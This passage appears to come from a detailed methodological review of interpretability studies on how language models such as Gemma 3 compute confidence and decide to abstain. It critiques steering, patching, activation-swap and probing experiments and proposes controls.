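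A mediation analysis assumes that the intermediate variable comes between the cause and the outcome. Kumaran and colleagues explicitly assume that steering shifts confidence and that this shift then changes abstention. But the model computes the probabilities of the five options last, just before it responds, so M₁ measures the response itself on a finer scale.

The table illustrates this with two changes for a single question. One lowers only option 5's score, by 1. The other strengthens the evidence for the best answer by enough to give the same M₁.

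| Change | Best answer | Other three answers | Abstain | M₁ | Best answer's share of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Option 5 less attractive | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.11 | +0.21 | 0.49 |
| More evidence for the best answer | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.19 | +0.21 | 0.64 |

The probabilities of the five options must add up to one, so when option 5 loses probability, the real answers gain it. The probability of the best answer rises from 0.37 to 0.44 even though its probability relative to the other real answers is unchanged. This helps explain why the changes in R and A were so closely correlated.

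The last column distinguishes the two changes. Kumaran and colleagues must have had the data for it, since finding the best answer requires the probabilities of all four options, but they do not report it. Reanalyzing the data this way would take little work and be fairly informative, but it would not be decisive, because the Phase 2 prompt allows for questions with no correct answer. The model may have chosen 5 because it rated all four options as wrong, and a lower probability for 5 could then reflect a real change in its confidence that one of them was right.

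Steering changed M₂ by only −0.0038 per unit of strength. From the strongest subtraction to the strongest addition, the estimated rule changes the probability of abstaining by about 1.5 percentage points, while actual abstention changes by 59.5. The analysis still attributes a quarter of the effect to M₂, because the regression gives it a coefficient of 56.6. At the abstention rates in this experiment, a change of one percentage point in probability should move the log-odds by 0.04 to 0.15, but this coefficient implies a move of 0.57, so M₂ must be a proxy for something else.

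The small change in M₂ isn't good evidence of a stable threshold either. If the best answer has more than half the probability, option 5 cannot be the most probable choice, with or without steering, so part of the curve relating R to abstention is fixed by arithmetic.

The direct effect of −0.32 probably reflects the regression's imperfect fit, since under greedy decoding the vector can affect the response only through the five probabilities. For example, the regression leaves out how close Gemma was to abstaining before steering, which determines how large a shift it takes to change the response.

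In Phase 4, Kumaran and colleagues compared GPT-4o's Phase 1 confidence with the probability it gave its best answer under threshold instructions. This second measure had a correlation of −0.91 with abstention, and once it was known, the instructed threshold mattered little. They call it "post-decisional", meaning that it already reflects the choice to answer or abstain, and they use Phase 1 confidence instead. The mediator in Phase 3 is also a probability measured while the model can abstain, so by the same reasoning it should count as post-decisional.

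### What else the vector could carry

Kumaran and colleagues sorted the questions by margin, which depends partly on how much Gemma favoured abstaining. The two groups' average margins differed by 0.50, of which 0.35 came from confidence in the answer and 0.15 from confidence in abstaining.

An analysis in their supplement suggests that these activations contain information beyond confidence. The researchers used Gemma's activations from just before it answered in Phase 1 to predict whether it would abstain in Phase 2. The activations predicted abstention well even after the researchers controlled for log-probability confidence and the confidence Gemma stated when asked (AUROC 0.77). When they controlled for the full set of probabilities over the four answers, the AUROC was still 0.75.

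Before Gemma had any option to abstain, its activations already contained information about which questions it would decline, and neither measure of confidence captured that information. The information could be a better internal estimate of confidence than either measure, although it counts somewhat against this that a probe trained to predict correctness from the same activations reached an AUROC of only 0.59, below the 0.63 of log-probability confidence. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the information comes from how the model processes the answer options, but they leave open what it is. The steering vector may well include some of this information, because it comes from the same position in the prompt, the last token before the answer.

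Other researchers might call such a vector an abstention direction. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the "refusal direction", which makes a model refuse harmless requests when added and comply with harmful ones when subtracted. The paper extends this idea to abstaining because a question is ambiguous or because the model lacks the knowledge to answer, and it uses the same steering formula as the one used on Gemma. A direction for abstaining from questions beyond the model's knowledge, with its sign reversed, should produce the same two-way shift as a direction for confidence.

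A more mundane possibility is that the vector partly affects how likely the model is to choose the number 5, whatever that option means. Abstaining was always option 5, both in the trials that produced the vector and in the trials that tested it, so balancing options 1 to 4 doesn't control for this.

There is good evidence that steering vectors can track an option's letter rather than its meaning. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) had four models judge whether behaviour in a given setting was taboo, normal or expected. They built vectors from prompts that listed these judgements as options A, B and C, then reassigned the letters while keeping the vectors fixed. If C changed from "expected" to "normal", a vector that carried the meaning should favour the new letter for "expected", while a vector tied to the letter should still favour C.

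Under all five reassignments, steering affected the old letter more than the old meaning. With the original letters, letter and meaning coincided, so steering moved the scores for both by 4.63 (in units of log-likelihood). After reassignment, the effect on the letter was between 3.00 and 4.13, and the effect on the meaning was between −0.97 and 2.18. Where the effect on the meaning was negative, steering towards "expected" moved the judgement the wrong way, although it would have looked successful with the original letters.

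These results do not clearly apply to Gemma's abstentions. Gao and colleagues found the opposite in a task about whether actions were good or bad, where the vectors mostly followed the meaning of the options rather than their letters. When they steered at four depths, from halfway through the network to seven-eighths, the effect on the letter emerged mainly at the later ones. The effect in Gemma peaked halfway through, which makes it less likely that the vector changes only the model's preference for the number 5. A simple check would be to move abstention to option 2, or give it a letter, and add the same vector.

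### How accurate were the added answers?

Steering also changed Gemma's accuracy on the questions it answered. Under the strongest subtraction, it answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. Under the strongest addition, it answered 93.0% and got 53.7% of those right.

These figures let us estimate the accuracy of the answers that steering added. Gemma answered 19.8% of all questions correctly in the first case (0.335 × 0.592) and 49.9% in the second (0.930 × 0.537). If it repeated all its first-case answers in the second, steering added answers to 59.5% of the questions and correct answers to 30.1%, so the added answers were about 51% accurate. Guessing among four options would be 25% accurate, so Gemma had been abstaining on many questions that it had a fair chance of answering correctly.

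The estimate assumes that steering changed which questions Gemma answered but not the answers themselves. This is probably only roughly true. On 18% of questions, offering GPT-4o a fifth option changed which of the four answers it ranked highest, even without steering.

The gap between 59% and 51% suggests that Gemma kept answering the questions it was more likely to get right. If the vector had made it answer and abstain at random, the two groups should have been equally accurate. But this evidence is weaker than the reported p-value makes it seem. Kumaran and colleagues report a significant decline in accuracy across steering strengths (p < 0.001), but that test compares averages for different strengths, all computed from the same 500 questions. The two groups contain about 168 and 298 questions, so the 8.6-point gap has a standard error of nearly five points.

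Gemma also chose which questions to answer less well than its confidence should have allowed. On the 1,000 main questions, its Phase 1 confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.63. Under an ordinary signal detection model, answering only the third of questions with the highest confidence should give an accuracy of about 67%, but accuracy under the strongest subtraction was 59%. Either the vector disrupted Gemma's ranking of the questions, or something besides Phase 1 confidence determined which ones it declined.

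Comparing this with unsteered Gemma would help to tell which, but the published Phase 2 figures conflict. The supplement reports that Gemma abstained on 27.2% of questions, but also that it answered 68.8%, which would mean it abstained on 31.2%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 57% if the abstention rate was 27.2%, or 60.5% if the rate was 31.2%.

However, better figures would not show what the vector changed, because a uniform rise in confidence, a lower threshold and a fixed push towards answering all predict the same accuracy, as shown earlier. Probabilities rose without an improvement in accuracy, which means steering made Gemma overconfident if the probability of the best answer is its confidence. But that probability may have risen only because option 5 became less attractive, in which case Gemma's confidence may not have changed.

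### The runs that are missing

Kumaran and colleagues compared steering with no steering. Neither the paper nor its supplement reports testing a random vector of the same length, or a vector built after shuffling the 50 questions between the two groups. Gao and colleagues tested random vectors of the same length and subtracted their average effect.

Comparing the margin vector with a random vector would be an easy test to pass. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random vector would be almost perpendicular to any direction that matters for abstention, so it would probably have little effect. The effect of a shuffled vector is harder to predict, because the vector is a difference between averages of real activations, which vary more in some directions than in others. If both had little effect, that would show that the margin vector has a special connection with abstention, which its large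 effect already makes likely, but it would not show that the connection is confidence.

Vectors designed to represent the rival explanations would be more informative. One could be derived from two groups of questions with the same balance among the four real answers but different probabilities of abstaining. Another could act directly on the output, lowering only the score of the token "5". If either vector reproduced the changes in abstention, probabilities and accuracy, those changes would no longer favour the confidence explanation.

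Kumaran and colleagues steered the model only with the Phase 2 prompt. In Phase 4, option 5 meant asking for help, so adding the vector there would test whether its effect persists when abstaining means something different. For the reasons already given, this test would not show whether the vector changes the model's confidence or its threshold for abstaining.

Steering with the Phase 1 prompt would be more revealing, because that prompt does not offer abstaining as a fifth option. A vector that raises confidence should still increase the probability of the chosen answer relative to the other three, whereas one that only makes abstaining less attractive would have no abstain option to act on. Kumaran and colleagues already use Phase 1 confidence in the rest of the study because the option to abstain cannot have affected it. In a later study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment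 More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) similarly has models answer and state their confidence before they learn that they may abstain.

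## Steering and swapping the activations behind stated confidence

Abstention is a rather indirect sign of confidence. A researcher can also ask a model how confident it is and study the activations behind its reply. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) did this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly with Gemma 3 27B, the model used in the abstention experiment.

They compared two hypotheses about when the model works out its confidence. Under the *just-in-time* hypothesis, it does so only when the prompt asks for a rating. Under the *cached retrieval* hypothesis, it does so while producing the answer, stores the result in its activations and retrieves it when asked. A state that exists before anyone asks for a rating would be a better candidate for an internal estimate of confidence than one found just before the response, which could be either an estimate or preparation for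 the response.

### The prompt, position by position

Gemma first answered general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA in its own words and got 77.4% right. In a separate run, the prompt contained each question and Gemma's answer, with instructions to rate how likely the answer was to be correct. Gemma had to choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%), without any reasoning. Each phrase began with a different token, so the first token identified the rating. The ratings separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71.

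The table lists the positions that the researchers steered, in the order in which they occur.

| Position in the prompt | What the model has read by then | Effect of steering on the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Colon before the answer | The question | None |
| First answer token | The question and the start of the answer | None |
| Last answer token | The question and the answer | Yes |
| Newline after the answer | The question and the answer | Yes, strongest at layers 21–25 |
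| Next token | One token more | None |
| Colon in the instructions | Also the ten phrases | None |
| Final colon | The whole prompt | Yes, strongest at layers 30–35 |

Attention brings in information only from earlier positions, so the activation at the newline cannot depend on the request for a rating, which comes later. If that activation contains an evaluation of the answer, the model evaluated the answer before it was asked to.

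That is a slightly weaker claim than cached retrieval, in which the model evaluates the answer while producing it. In these runs Gemma was reading an answer, and the prompt's opening line referred to an answer it had "previously provided", which may itself invite evaluation. Kumaran and colleagues point out that reading an answer gives the same newline activation as writing it, but this holds only if the preceding text is the same. Here it differed, because the prompt that originally elicited the answers put the confidence instructions first.

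### Steering

Kumaran and colleagues built and scaled the vector as in the abstention experiment, again using only correct answers, but contrasted 25 "Almost certain" trials with 25 "No chance" trials. They used strengths of 2 and 5, compared with a maximum of 2 in the abstention experiment. They tested 200 questions at each layer and position, and the average rating without steering was 0.55. They also used another model to check the answers for words such as "maybe" and "probably" and found none, so the vector does not simply encode hedging in the answers.

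Adding the vector at the newline and the final colon raised the ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. Steering at the last answer token also shifted the ratings, but the researchers set that position aside because steering there could change the answer's meaning as well as the model's confidence in it.

Shifting stated confidence both up and down is weak evidence by itself, and at the final colon it is no stronger than it was for abstention. The residual stream there directly produces the rating, so a vector could simply make the words "Almost certain" more likely. At the newline, a vector can affect the rating only through attention from later tokens, so that result is harder to explain as a direct effect on the output words.

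It is still unclear what information the later tokens receive. The vector contains whatever distinguishes correct answers that Gemma rated as certain from correct answers that it rated as having no chance of being right. Confidence is one such difference, and the obscurity of the subject could be another.

### Patching a clean activation into a corrupted run

*Activation patching* replaces activations in one run with those from another. Here, the researchers took 200 questions that Gemma had rated with high confidence and replaced the input vectors of the answer tokens with averages from other trials. Gemma could no longer tell what the answer was, and its ratings fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original activation at a single position and layer, leaving the rest of the run corrupted, and calculated

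recovery = (patched − corrupted)/(clean − corrupted)

At layer 25, restoring the newline recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered effectively none (−1.4%). For example, if the rating was 0.95 in the clean run and 0.05 in the corrupted one, a 24.3% recovery would raise it to about 0.27. Restoring the final colon recovered almost all of the lost confidence after layer 30, but this is close to inevitable because so little processing remains between that position and the output.

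Patching uses an activation that the model produced for that question, so the result does not depend on the method for building a steering vector. The result shows that the activation at the newline holds enough information to restore part of the confidence rating. Kumaran and colleagues expected only partial recovery because the corruption still spread through every other position.

The restored activation might contain an evaluation of the answer, or just enough information about the answer for the model to evaluate it later. Either would raise the rating. Because the corruption removed both the answer and any confidence in it, patching cannot show which of the two was restored.

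### Replacing an activation with an average

Steering and patching show that the activation at the newline can influence the rating, but not that the rating normally depends on it. Kumaran and colleagues tested for this dependence by replacing the activation at one position with its average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials, which removes information specific to the question.

The replacement partly disrupted ratings when made at the newline, most strongly at layer 25, and when made at the final colon after layer 30. It had no effect at the next token. Kumaran and colleagues measured disruption by how often the first token of the rating changed and how far the model's preference for its original rating fell. They did not expect ratings to move towards the middle of the scale, because the average of high-confidence and low-confidence activations need not represent medium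 confidence.

The newline therefore contributes to the rating in ordinary runs. But as with patching, the replacement removes information about the answer along with any evaluation of it.

### Swapping activations between questions

To separate confidence from content, the researchers moved the newline activation from one question's run (the donor) into another's (the recipient). They paired each of 400 high-confidence and 400 low-confidence recipients with a high-confidence donor in one condition and a low-confidence donor in the other. Donors and recipients had questions and answers of similar length.

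Any swap brings in information about the donor's question, which could disrupt the rating. Swaps between trials with similar ratings measure that disruption. In a hypothetical example, a recipient's rating falls from 0.90 to 0.80 with a high-confidence donor and to 0.60 with a low-confidence one. The swap itself accounts for the first 0.10 of the drop, and the donor's lower confidence accounts for the further 0.20.

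Swapping in activations from low-confidence trials lowered high ratings, and swapping in activations from high-confidence trials raised low ones. Both changes were larger than those in the control swaps. The effect was strongest at layer 26 for the newline and appeared at later layers for the final colon. Swaps at the next token had no effect. There is less low-confidence data than the figure of 400 trials implies, because only 221 low-confidence trials were available and the researchers reused some.

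This experiment is the most informative so far because the donor's confidence carried over to an unrelated question. If the newline held only the content of the donor's answer, a model evaluating that content afresh would find an answer to a different question, and Gemma's original confidence in that answer should have made little difference.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the newline does not merely encode content that correlates with confidence. The swap does not fully support this, because it rules out only content specific to one question. A general feature that correlates with confidence would transfer just as well. For example, if Gemma is usually unsure about obscure people, an activation that marks the subject as obscure could lower the confidence rating for any question it is swapped into. The high- and low-confidence donors would also have differed in how often their answers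 were correct. Matching them for correctness and for the popularity of the subject would make the test stricter.

### Blocking attention to trace the route

The researchers next used *attention blocking*, which sets the weight that one position gives to another to zero, so that no information passes directly between them in the blocked layers. The original prompt has more than a hundred tokens between the newline and the final colon, so they also wrote a short prompt that asks for a digit from 0 to 9 almost immediately after the answer. With the short prompt, they blocked attention in 12 consecutive layers at a time in 500 trials.

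| Prompt | Blocked connection | Ratings that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Final colon reading the next token (control) | about 10% |
| Short | Final colon reading the question and answer | about 10% |
| Short | Final colon reading the newline | about 21%, at layers 30–36 |
| Short | Newline reading the answer | about 20%, at layers 22–28 |
| Long | Final colon reading the question and answer | about 10%, as in the control |
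| Long | Final colon reading the newline | no effect |
| Long | All later tokens reading the newline | 20% |
| Long | All tokens reading the answer | 70% |
| Long | All tokens except the newline reading the answer | 40% |

In the short prompt, information seems to pass from the answer to the newline in the middle layers, then to the final colon about eight layers later. This matches the order of the peaks under steering. The model does not seem to evaluate the answer separately at the final colon, since cutting the colon off from the question and answer had no more effect than the control.

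The evidence for cached retrieval is weaker with the long prompt. When only the newline could attend to the answer, 40% of ratings changed, compared with 70% when no later token could, so the newline does pass on useful information. But 40% is still a lot, so some information normally reaches the rating another way. Later tokens may attend to an evaluation stored at the last answer token. The model may also evaluate the answer at the instruction tokens, after the request for a rating has begun. That would be a form of just-in-time computation, and blocking the final colon could not reveal it. Kumaran and colleagues call cached retrieval the dominant pathway and accept that others may contribute.

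These percentages also count every change equally, so a rating that goes from 9 to 8 counts as much as one that goes from 9 to 0.

### Confidence that a probe can read and the model ignores

Kumaran and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations at each position to predict the rating and whether the answer was right. They could decode this information in earlier layers at the newline than at the final colon. They could also decode it at the next token and at the colon in the instructions, where steering had no effect.

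These positions resemble the visual neurons whose response to mismatched images is not used in later processing. Information about confidence may spread to many positions after the newline, including some that have little effect on later tokens.

An intervention may also have no effect because of redundancy. If several positions hold the same information, removing one copy may change nothing even though the model uses them all. This is a serious problem for replacing activations with averages, but less so for patching, because restoring one copy in a corrupted run should help if the model uses that copy at later tokens. Intervening at the next token had no effect with either method or with steering, so that position is probably not part of the mechanism.

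### The colon before the answer

Steering, patching and replacement at the colon before the answer also had no effect on the rating. A probe at the colon explained about 20% of the variance in ratings, compared with about 75% for a probe at the newline.

When Gemma first answers a question, the residual stream at this colon produces the first token of the answer, so it should hold some of the evidence behind the choice of answer. Kumaran and colleagues infer that ratings do not rely mainly on that evidence, which would favour a second-order account, where a separate process evaluates the answer. But the rating prompt already contains the answer, and Gemma may retrieve the same evidence again while reading it, even if the activations at the colon are changed.

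The null result seems to conflict with the abstention experiment, in which steering at a colon before the answer worked very well, but the two prompts differ in what follows the colon. In the abstention prompt, the colon was the last token, and the activations at that position produced the choice between answering and abstaining. In the rating prompt, the answer after the colon was already fixed, and the model read it and all the instructions before giving a rating.

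The colon in the abstention prompt therefore corresponds to the final colon of the rating prompt. Steering works at both colons and at similar depths, with the effect peaking at layer 31 for abstention and at layers 30–35 for ratings. At the newline, it peaked at layers 21–25. The abstention result is therefore more like the result at the final colon, where a vector may be acting on the response, than the result at the newline.

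The tasks differ as well. In the abstention study by Kumaran and colleagues, the four possible answers came before the colon, so Gemma could start to evaluate them by that point. A probe at this colon explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% of the variance in log-probability confidence. A probe at the end of the question, before the options, explained almost none. The colon before the answer may therefore matter more to stated confidence in multiple-choice questions than it did in TriviaQA. An experimenter could test this by steering the activations at that colon in multiple-choice questions and asking for a rating afterwards.

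### Did the interventions stay within natural variation?

An intervention may push activations into a state that the model never reaches by itself, and the resulting behaviour might be weak evidence of how the model normally works. To check for this, Kumaran and colleagues compared altered activations at layer 25 with unaltered ones. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, and the ratio of the vectors' lengths. As a baseline, they calculated the same measures between pairs of ordinary trials.

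| Steering at layer 25 | Cosine, vector added | Cosine, vector subtracted | 5th percentile for ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newline, strength 2 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Newline, strength 5 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| Next token, strength 2 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| Next token, strength 5 | 0.995 | 0.993 | 0.997 |

Steering at strength 5 went outside the natural range, although the paper describes all the interventions as well within it. The reported cosine of 0.992 is an angle of about 7.3 degrees, twice the 3.6 degrees at the edge of the range. The length ratios were within the range, as were both measures for patching and for replacement with averages. Steering at strength 2 had its effects while staying within the range, so the main finding does not depend on the stronger setting.

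Cosine may be a poor measure of change in this model, however. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that in smaller Gemma 3 models, a single dimension of the residual stream can be so much larger than the others that it inflates the cosine between activations. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) described the same problem in earlier language models. In Gemma 3 27B, ordinary trials about different questions have cosines of 0.998 or more, which suggests that something similar happens there. If so, large changes in the other dimensions could leave the cosine almost unchanged.

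The lengths support the same conclusion. At strength 5, the vector is 15% as long as the stream, so adding it would lengthen the stream by about 1% if the two were perpendicular. Instead, it shortened the stream by 9% at the newline and lengthened it by 10% at the next token. Much of the vector must therefore lie along the stream's own direction, as it would if one huge dimension dominated both. The check and the steering are worth repeating without that dimension.

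A better measure of distance from natural activations would not establish that an intervention works through the model's normal pathways either. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that common interventions often push activations outside their natural range. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can also activate a pathway the model never normally uses and still produce the expected behaviour. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models and tested whether distance from natural activations could identify the interventions that worked through them. Two common distance measures reached an AUROC of at most 0.62 and often fell below 0.5, so the misleading interventions were often closer to natural activations than the sound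 ones.

Liu and Chen had more success with a test on later neurons. They held these neurons to the ranges seen in natural runs with the same output and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The test worked well when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but much less well when only their combination was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, they found at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range neurons, so the problem may be uncommon. Nobody has yet applied this test to confidence.

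Kumaran and colleagues have another argument that does not rely on the natural range. Their interventions altered the activations at the newline and the next token by similar amounts, but only the changes at the newline affected ratings. General disruption should have affected ratings at both positions, unless the model hardly uses the next token. The swaps between trials with similar ratings are a better control because they disturb the newline itself.

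### Other prompts and models

The main pattern also appeared with a prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 100, and with questions from two other datasets, BigMath and MMLU. On MMLU, where Gemma mostly gave high ratings, the swaps mainly raised low ratings.

Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model with 28 layers, gave similar results for steering, patching, replacement and swapping. Steering had less effect than in Gemma, perhaps partly because Qwen rarely used the ends of the scale, so the researchers had to contrast "Likely" with "Unlikely" trials.

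Magistral Small is a 24-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. About 92% of its ratings were "Almost certain". Patching the activations at the newline restored confidence, and swapping them shifted ratings, mostly upwards. But replacing them with an average had no more effect than doing the same at the next token. Probing showed that information about the rating built up over the reasoning, and that the last reasoning token held about as much of it as the newline. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the model can use the information in the reasoning instead. If so, the newline activations are sufficient to influence the rating but not necessary for it.

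They did not test this explanation by replacing both positions at once, but a related experiment on Gemma makes it more plausible. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma its own TriviaQA answers and asked whether each was correct, yes or no. Replacing the newline alone had no effect on how well Gemma distinguished right answers from wrong ones. At layer 27, replacing the last answer token reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.82, and replacing both reduced it to 0.31, so the newline's contribution was visible only when the answer token was also replaced.

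### A rating is still a report

All these interventions were judged by their effect on the model's rating. They are good evidence that, after answering, Gemma stores something that later drives the rating. But as in the neurofeedback experiment, a higher rating could reflect more confidence or only a greater tendency to give high ratings.

A preference for particular words is less likely to explain the effect of changing the activation at the newline than at the final colon. The prompts that ask for phrases and those that ask for numbers from 0 to 100 are identical up to the newline, so the same question and answer produce the same activation there. Changing it affects both kinds of rating. But that would also happen if the activation encoded a general tendency to rate generously.

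Steering may change how a model reports its confidence, at least late in the network. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, examined wrong answers that two small models had rated highly, and traced the inflated ratings to a small set of components in the middle and late layers, acting at the final token. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections, under 0.6% of the total, removed 74–79% of the models' bias toward high ratings over low ones. They stress that they measured stated confidence, not the model's underlying uncertainty. Steering at the final colon may therefore change only this reporting step.

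Kumaran and colleagues propose telling a model to respond "confidently" or "uncertainly" and testing whether the instruction changes the newline activation or only the later reporting stage. If the newline activation changed, the stored state would contain information about the manner of response as well as the quality of the answer.

The yes-or-no experiment provides some evidence beyond ratings. Corrupting the answer reduced Gemma's d′ from 1.17 to 0.09, and restoring the newline activation at layer 30 brought it back to 0.89, a recovery of 74%. A tendency to say "yes" more often would not by itself raise d′, so the newline must have supplied information about which answers were right. But patching restores the entire activation, including anything it holds about the content of the answer. The result therefore shows that this position matters to a second kind of judgement, but not that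 the direction that raises ratings is responsible.

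## Whether stated confidence tracks correctness or readiness to commit

A model that rates its answer at 90% may be estimating the chance that the answer is right, or only showing how willing it is to stand by that answer. The abstention study by Kumaran and colleagues gives some reason to suspect that stated confidence reflects willingness. In all four models tested, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers less well than log-probability confidence did, but it still helped predict which questions a model would decline in a regression that included both measures. This is odd if models decline questions because they expect to get them wrong, since stated confidence was the poorer guide to errors.

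In a follow-up paper, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects "commit-readiness", a model's disposition to stand behind its answer.

### The decision–truth gap

The experiment uses three separate prompts. In the first, the model answers a question. In the second, it sees its answer and rates how likely that answer is to be correct, using either one of ten phrases or a number from 0 to 100. In the third, it sees the answer again and chooses between A, which passes the answer to a fictitious user, and B, which replaces it with "I don't know". The first two prompts don't mention abstaining. When Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B, abstention was a fifth option alongside the answers, but here the model chooses whether to abstain only after it has answered.

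Kumaran tested four models that answered directly (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B) on SimpleQA and on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions. Four reasoning models, one of them Qwen 3 235B in its thinking mode, also took two harder tests. For each measure of confidence, Kumaran calculated

decision–truth gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

The AUROC for abstention is the chance that an answer the model committed to had higher confidence than one it withheld. On SimpleQA, Gemma 3's confidence ratings, given as phrases, predicted abstention (AUROC 0.79) better than correctness (0.56).

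The average gap for stated confidence was +0.16 across 46 combinations of model, dataset, rating format and abstention prompt. The average gap for log-probability confidence was statistically indistinguishable from zero across 23 combinations, and was +0.015 for the models that answered directly. On SimpleQA, however, the log-probability gap was +0.14 for Gemma 3 and +0.10 for GPT-4o.

The result does not depend on how strongly the third prompt urges caution. The standard version of that prompt warned that some questions had no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Without the warning, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%, but the gap for its ratings in phrases rose from +0.12 to +0.18.

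### Why a perfect estimate also produces a gap

Suppose a model is 90% confident on half of its questions and 50% confident on the other half, and is right at exactly those rates. If it abstains whenever its confidence is below 70%, its confidence predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. For correctness, the AUROC is only 0.74, because half of the answers at 50% are right and a tenth of those at 90% are wrong. The gap of 0.26 is well above the average Kumaran measured, even though this model's confidence is a perfectly calibrated estimate of correctness and nothing else.

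Any graded signal that a model compares with a threshold will tend to track the model's decision more closely than its correctness, because the model makes the decision from the signal, while correctness also depends on facts the model may not know. Kumaran recognises this and does not base the argument on that difference.

The contrast with log-probability confidence suggests that the abstention decision is closer to the rating than to the answer probabilities. But this could simply be because the rating and abstention prompts both show the model a finished answer to evaluate, while the log-probabilities come from the run that produced the answer.

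### What remains after removing the evidence

Kumaran next compares two accounts of stated confidence. In the first, stated confidence is a noisy reading of the model's evidence that its answer is right. In the second, it is the sum of that evidence and a component unrelated to correctness that inclines the model to commit or abstain. In both, the model abstains when its stated confidence falls below a threshold, so both predict a gap.

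To separate them, Kumaran used log-probability confidence as a stand-in for the evidence and fitted, for each model and dataset,

stated confidence = a + b × (log-probability confidence) + residual

Kumaran predicts that if the first account is right, the residual should be noise and predict neither abstention nor correctness. If the second is right, it should predict abstention but not correctness. The table gives AUROCs for ratings expressed as phrases.

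| Dataset and model | Correctness, rating | Correctness, residual | Abstention, rating | Abstention, residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, Gemma 3 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| SimpleQA, Gemma 4 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| SimpleQA, GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| SimpleQA, Qwen 3 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
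| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen 3 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.63 |

When Kumaran removed log-probability confidence from stated confidence, the residual predicted abstention in all eight cases, with a median AUROC of 0.64. Its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, about chance. When Kumaran instead removed stated confidence from log-probability confidence, the residual predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63). The two residuals predicted abstention about equally well (p = 0.23 for the difference), but only the log-probability residual consistently predicted correctness.

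This depends on how well log-probability confidence stands in for the model's evidence, which nobody can observe directly. It is a reasonable proxy for the models that answered directly, because it separated right from wrong answers better than the ratings did in every case, and the ratings typically added only about 2% of the explained variation in correctness. It is a much weaker proxy for reasoning models, because by the end of a long chain of reasoning a model usually gives nearly all the probability to one answer. In four of the seven available comparisons, reasoning models' ratings predicted correctness better than log-probabilities did. Kumaran therefore treats log-probabilities as only a partial reference for these models.

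More seriously, the residual cannot separate the two accounts as Kumaran describes them. Let z be the evidence about correctness and n an error unrelated to it, both normally distributed with the same spread. Stated confidence is z + n, and the model abstains when this sum is below zero. Subtracting z leaves only the error n, but n helps determine the decision, because a high n pushes some answers above the threshold and a low n pushes others below it.

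The AUROC of n is 5/6, or 0.83, for abstention and 0.5 for correctness. Among the answers the model commits to, n is distributed like the larger of two independent draws, and among those it withholds, like the smaller of two. A committed answer therefore has a lower n than a withheld one only if its pair holds the two lowest of all four draws, which happens one time in six.

An imperfect estimate of correctness therefore produces the same pattern as a separate commitment component, as long as the same errors affect both the rating and the decision. They probably do, since both prompts contain the same question and answer. The models that answered directly also used greedy decoding, so the "noise" in their ratings isn't random fluctuation and could come partly from answers that a model consistently misjudges.

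The analysis rules out the explanation that errors enter only when the model states its rating, because such errors wouldn't predict a decision it made in a separate run. The ratings must share something with the decision that log-probabilities don't capture, and this shared component does little to predict which answers are right.

Kumaran emphasizes the correctness AUROCs below 0.5, where a lower residual went with more abstention but also with more correct answers. If the residual carried extra evidence about correctness, lower values should go with fewer correct answers. However, the subtraction can create this reversal by itself when a model gives nearly the same rating every time. Gemma 4 gave a rating of 100 on 98.6% of the MMLU-Pro trials. Subtracting a multiple of log-probability confidence from a near-constant rating reverses the log-probability ranking. That ranking had an AUROC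 of 0.79 for correctness, so a full reversal would give 0.21, close to the residual's AUROC of 0.215.

Ratings given as phrases varied more but could take only ten values, so the same effect may explain some of the low figures in the table. This effect cannot explain why the residual predicts abstention, because reversing the log-probability ranking would make that prediction worse.

### Reading the decision before the model has to make it

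Kumaran also looked for the later decision about whether to abstain in Gemma 4's activations just after the answer, where earlier interventions had changed Gemma 3's ratings. The prompt contained the question, the options and the model's answer, but did not mention abstaining. At each layer, Kumaran trained one linear probe to predict whether the answer was correct and another to predict whether the model would later abstain.

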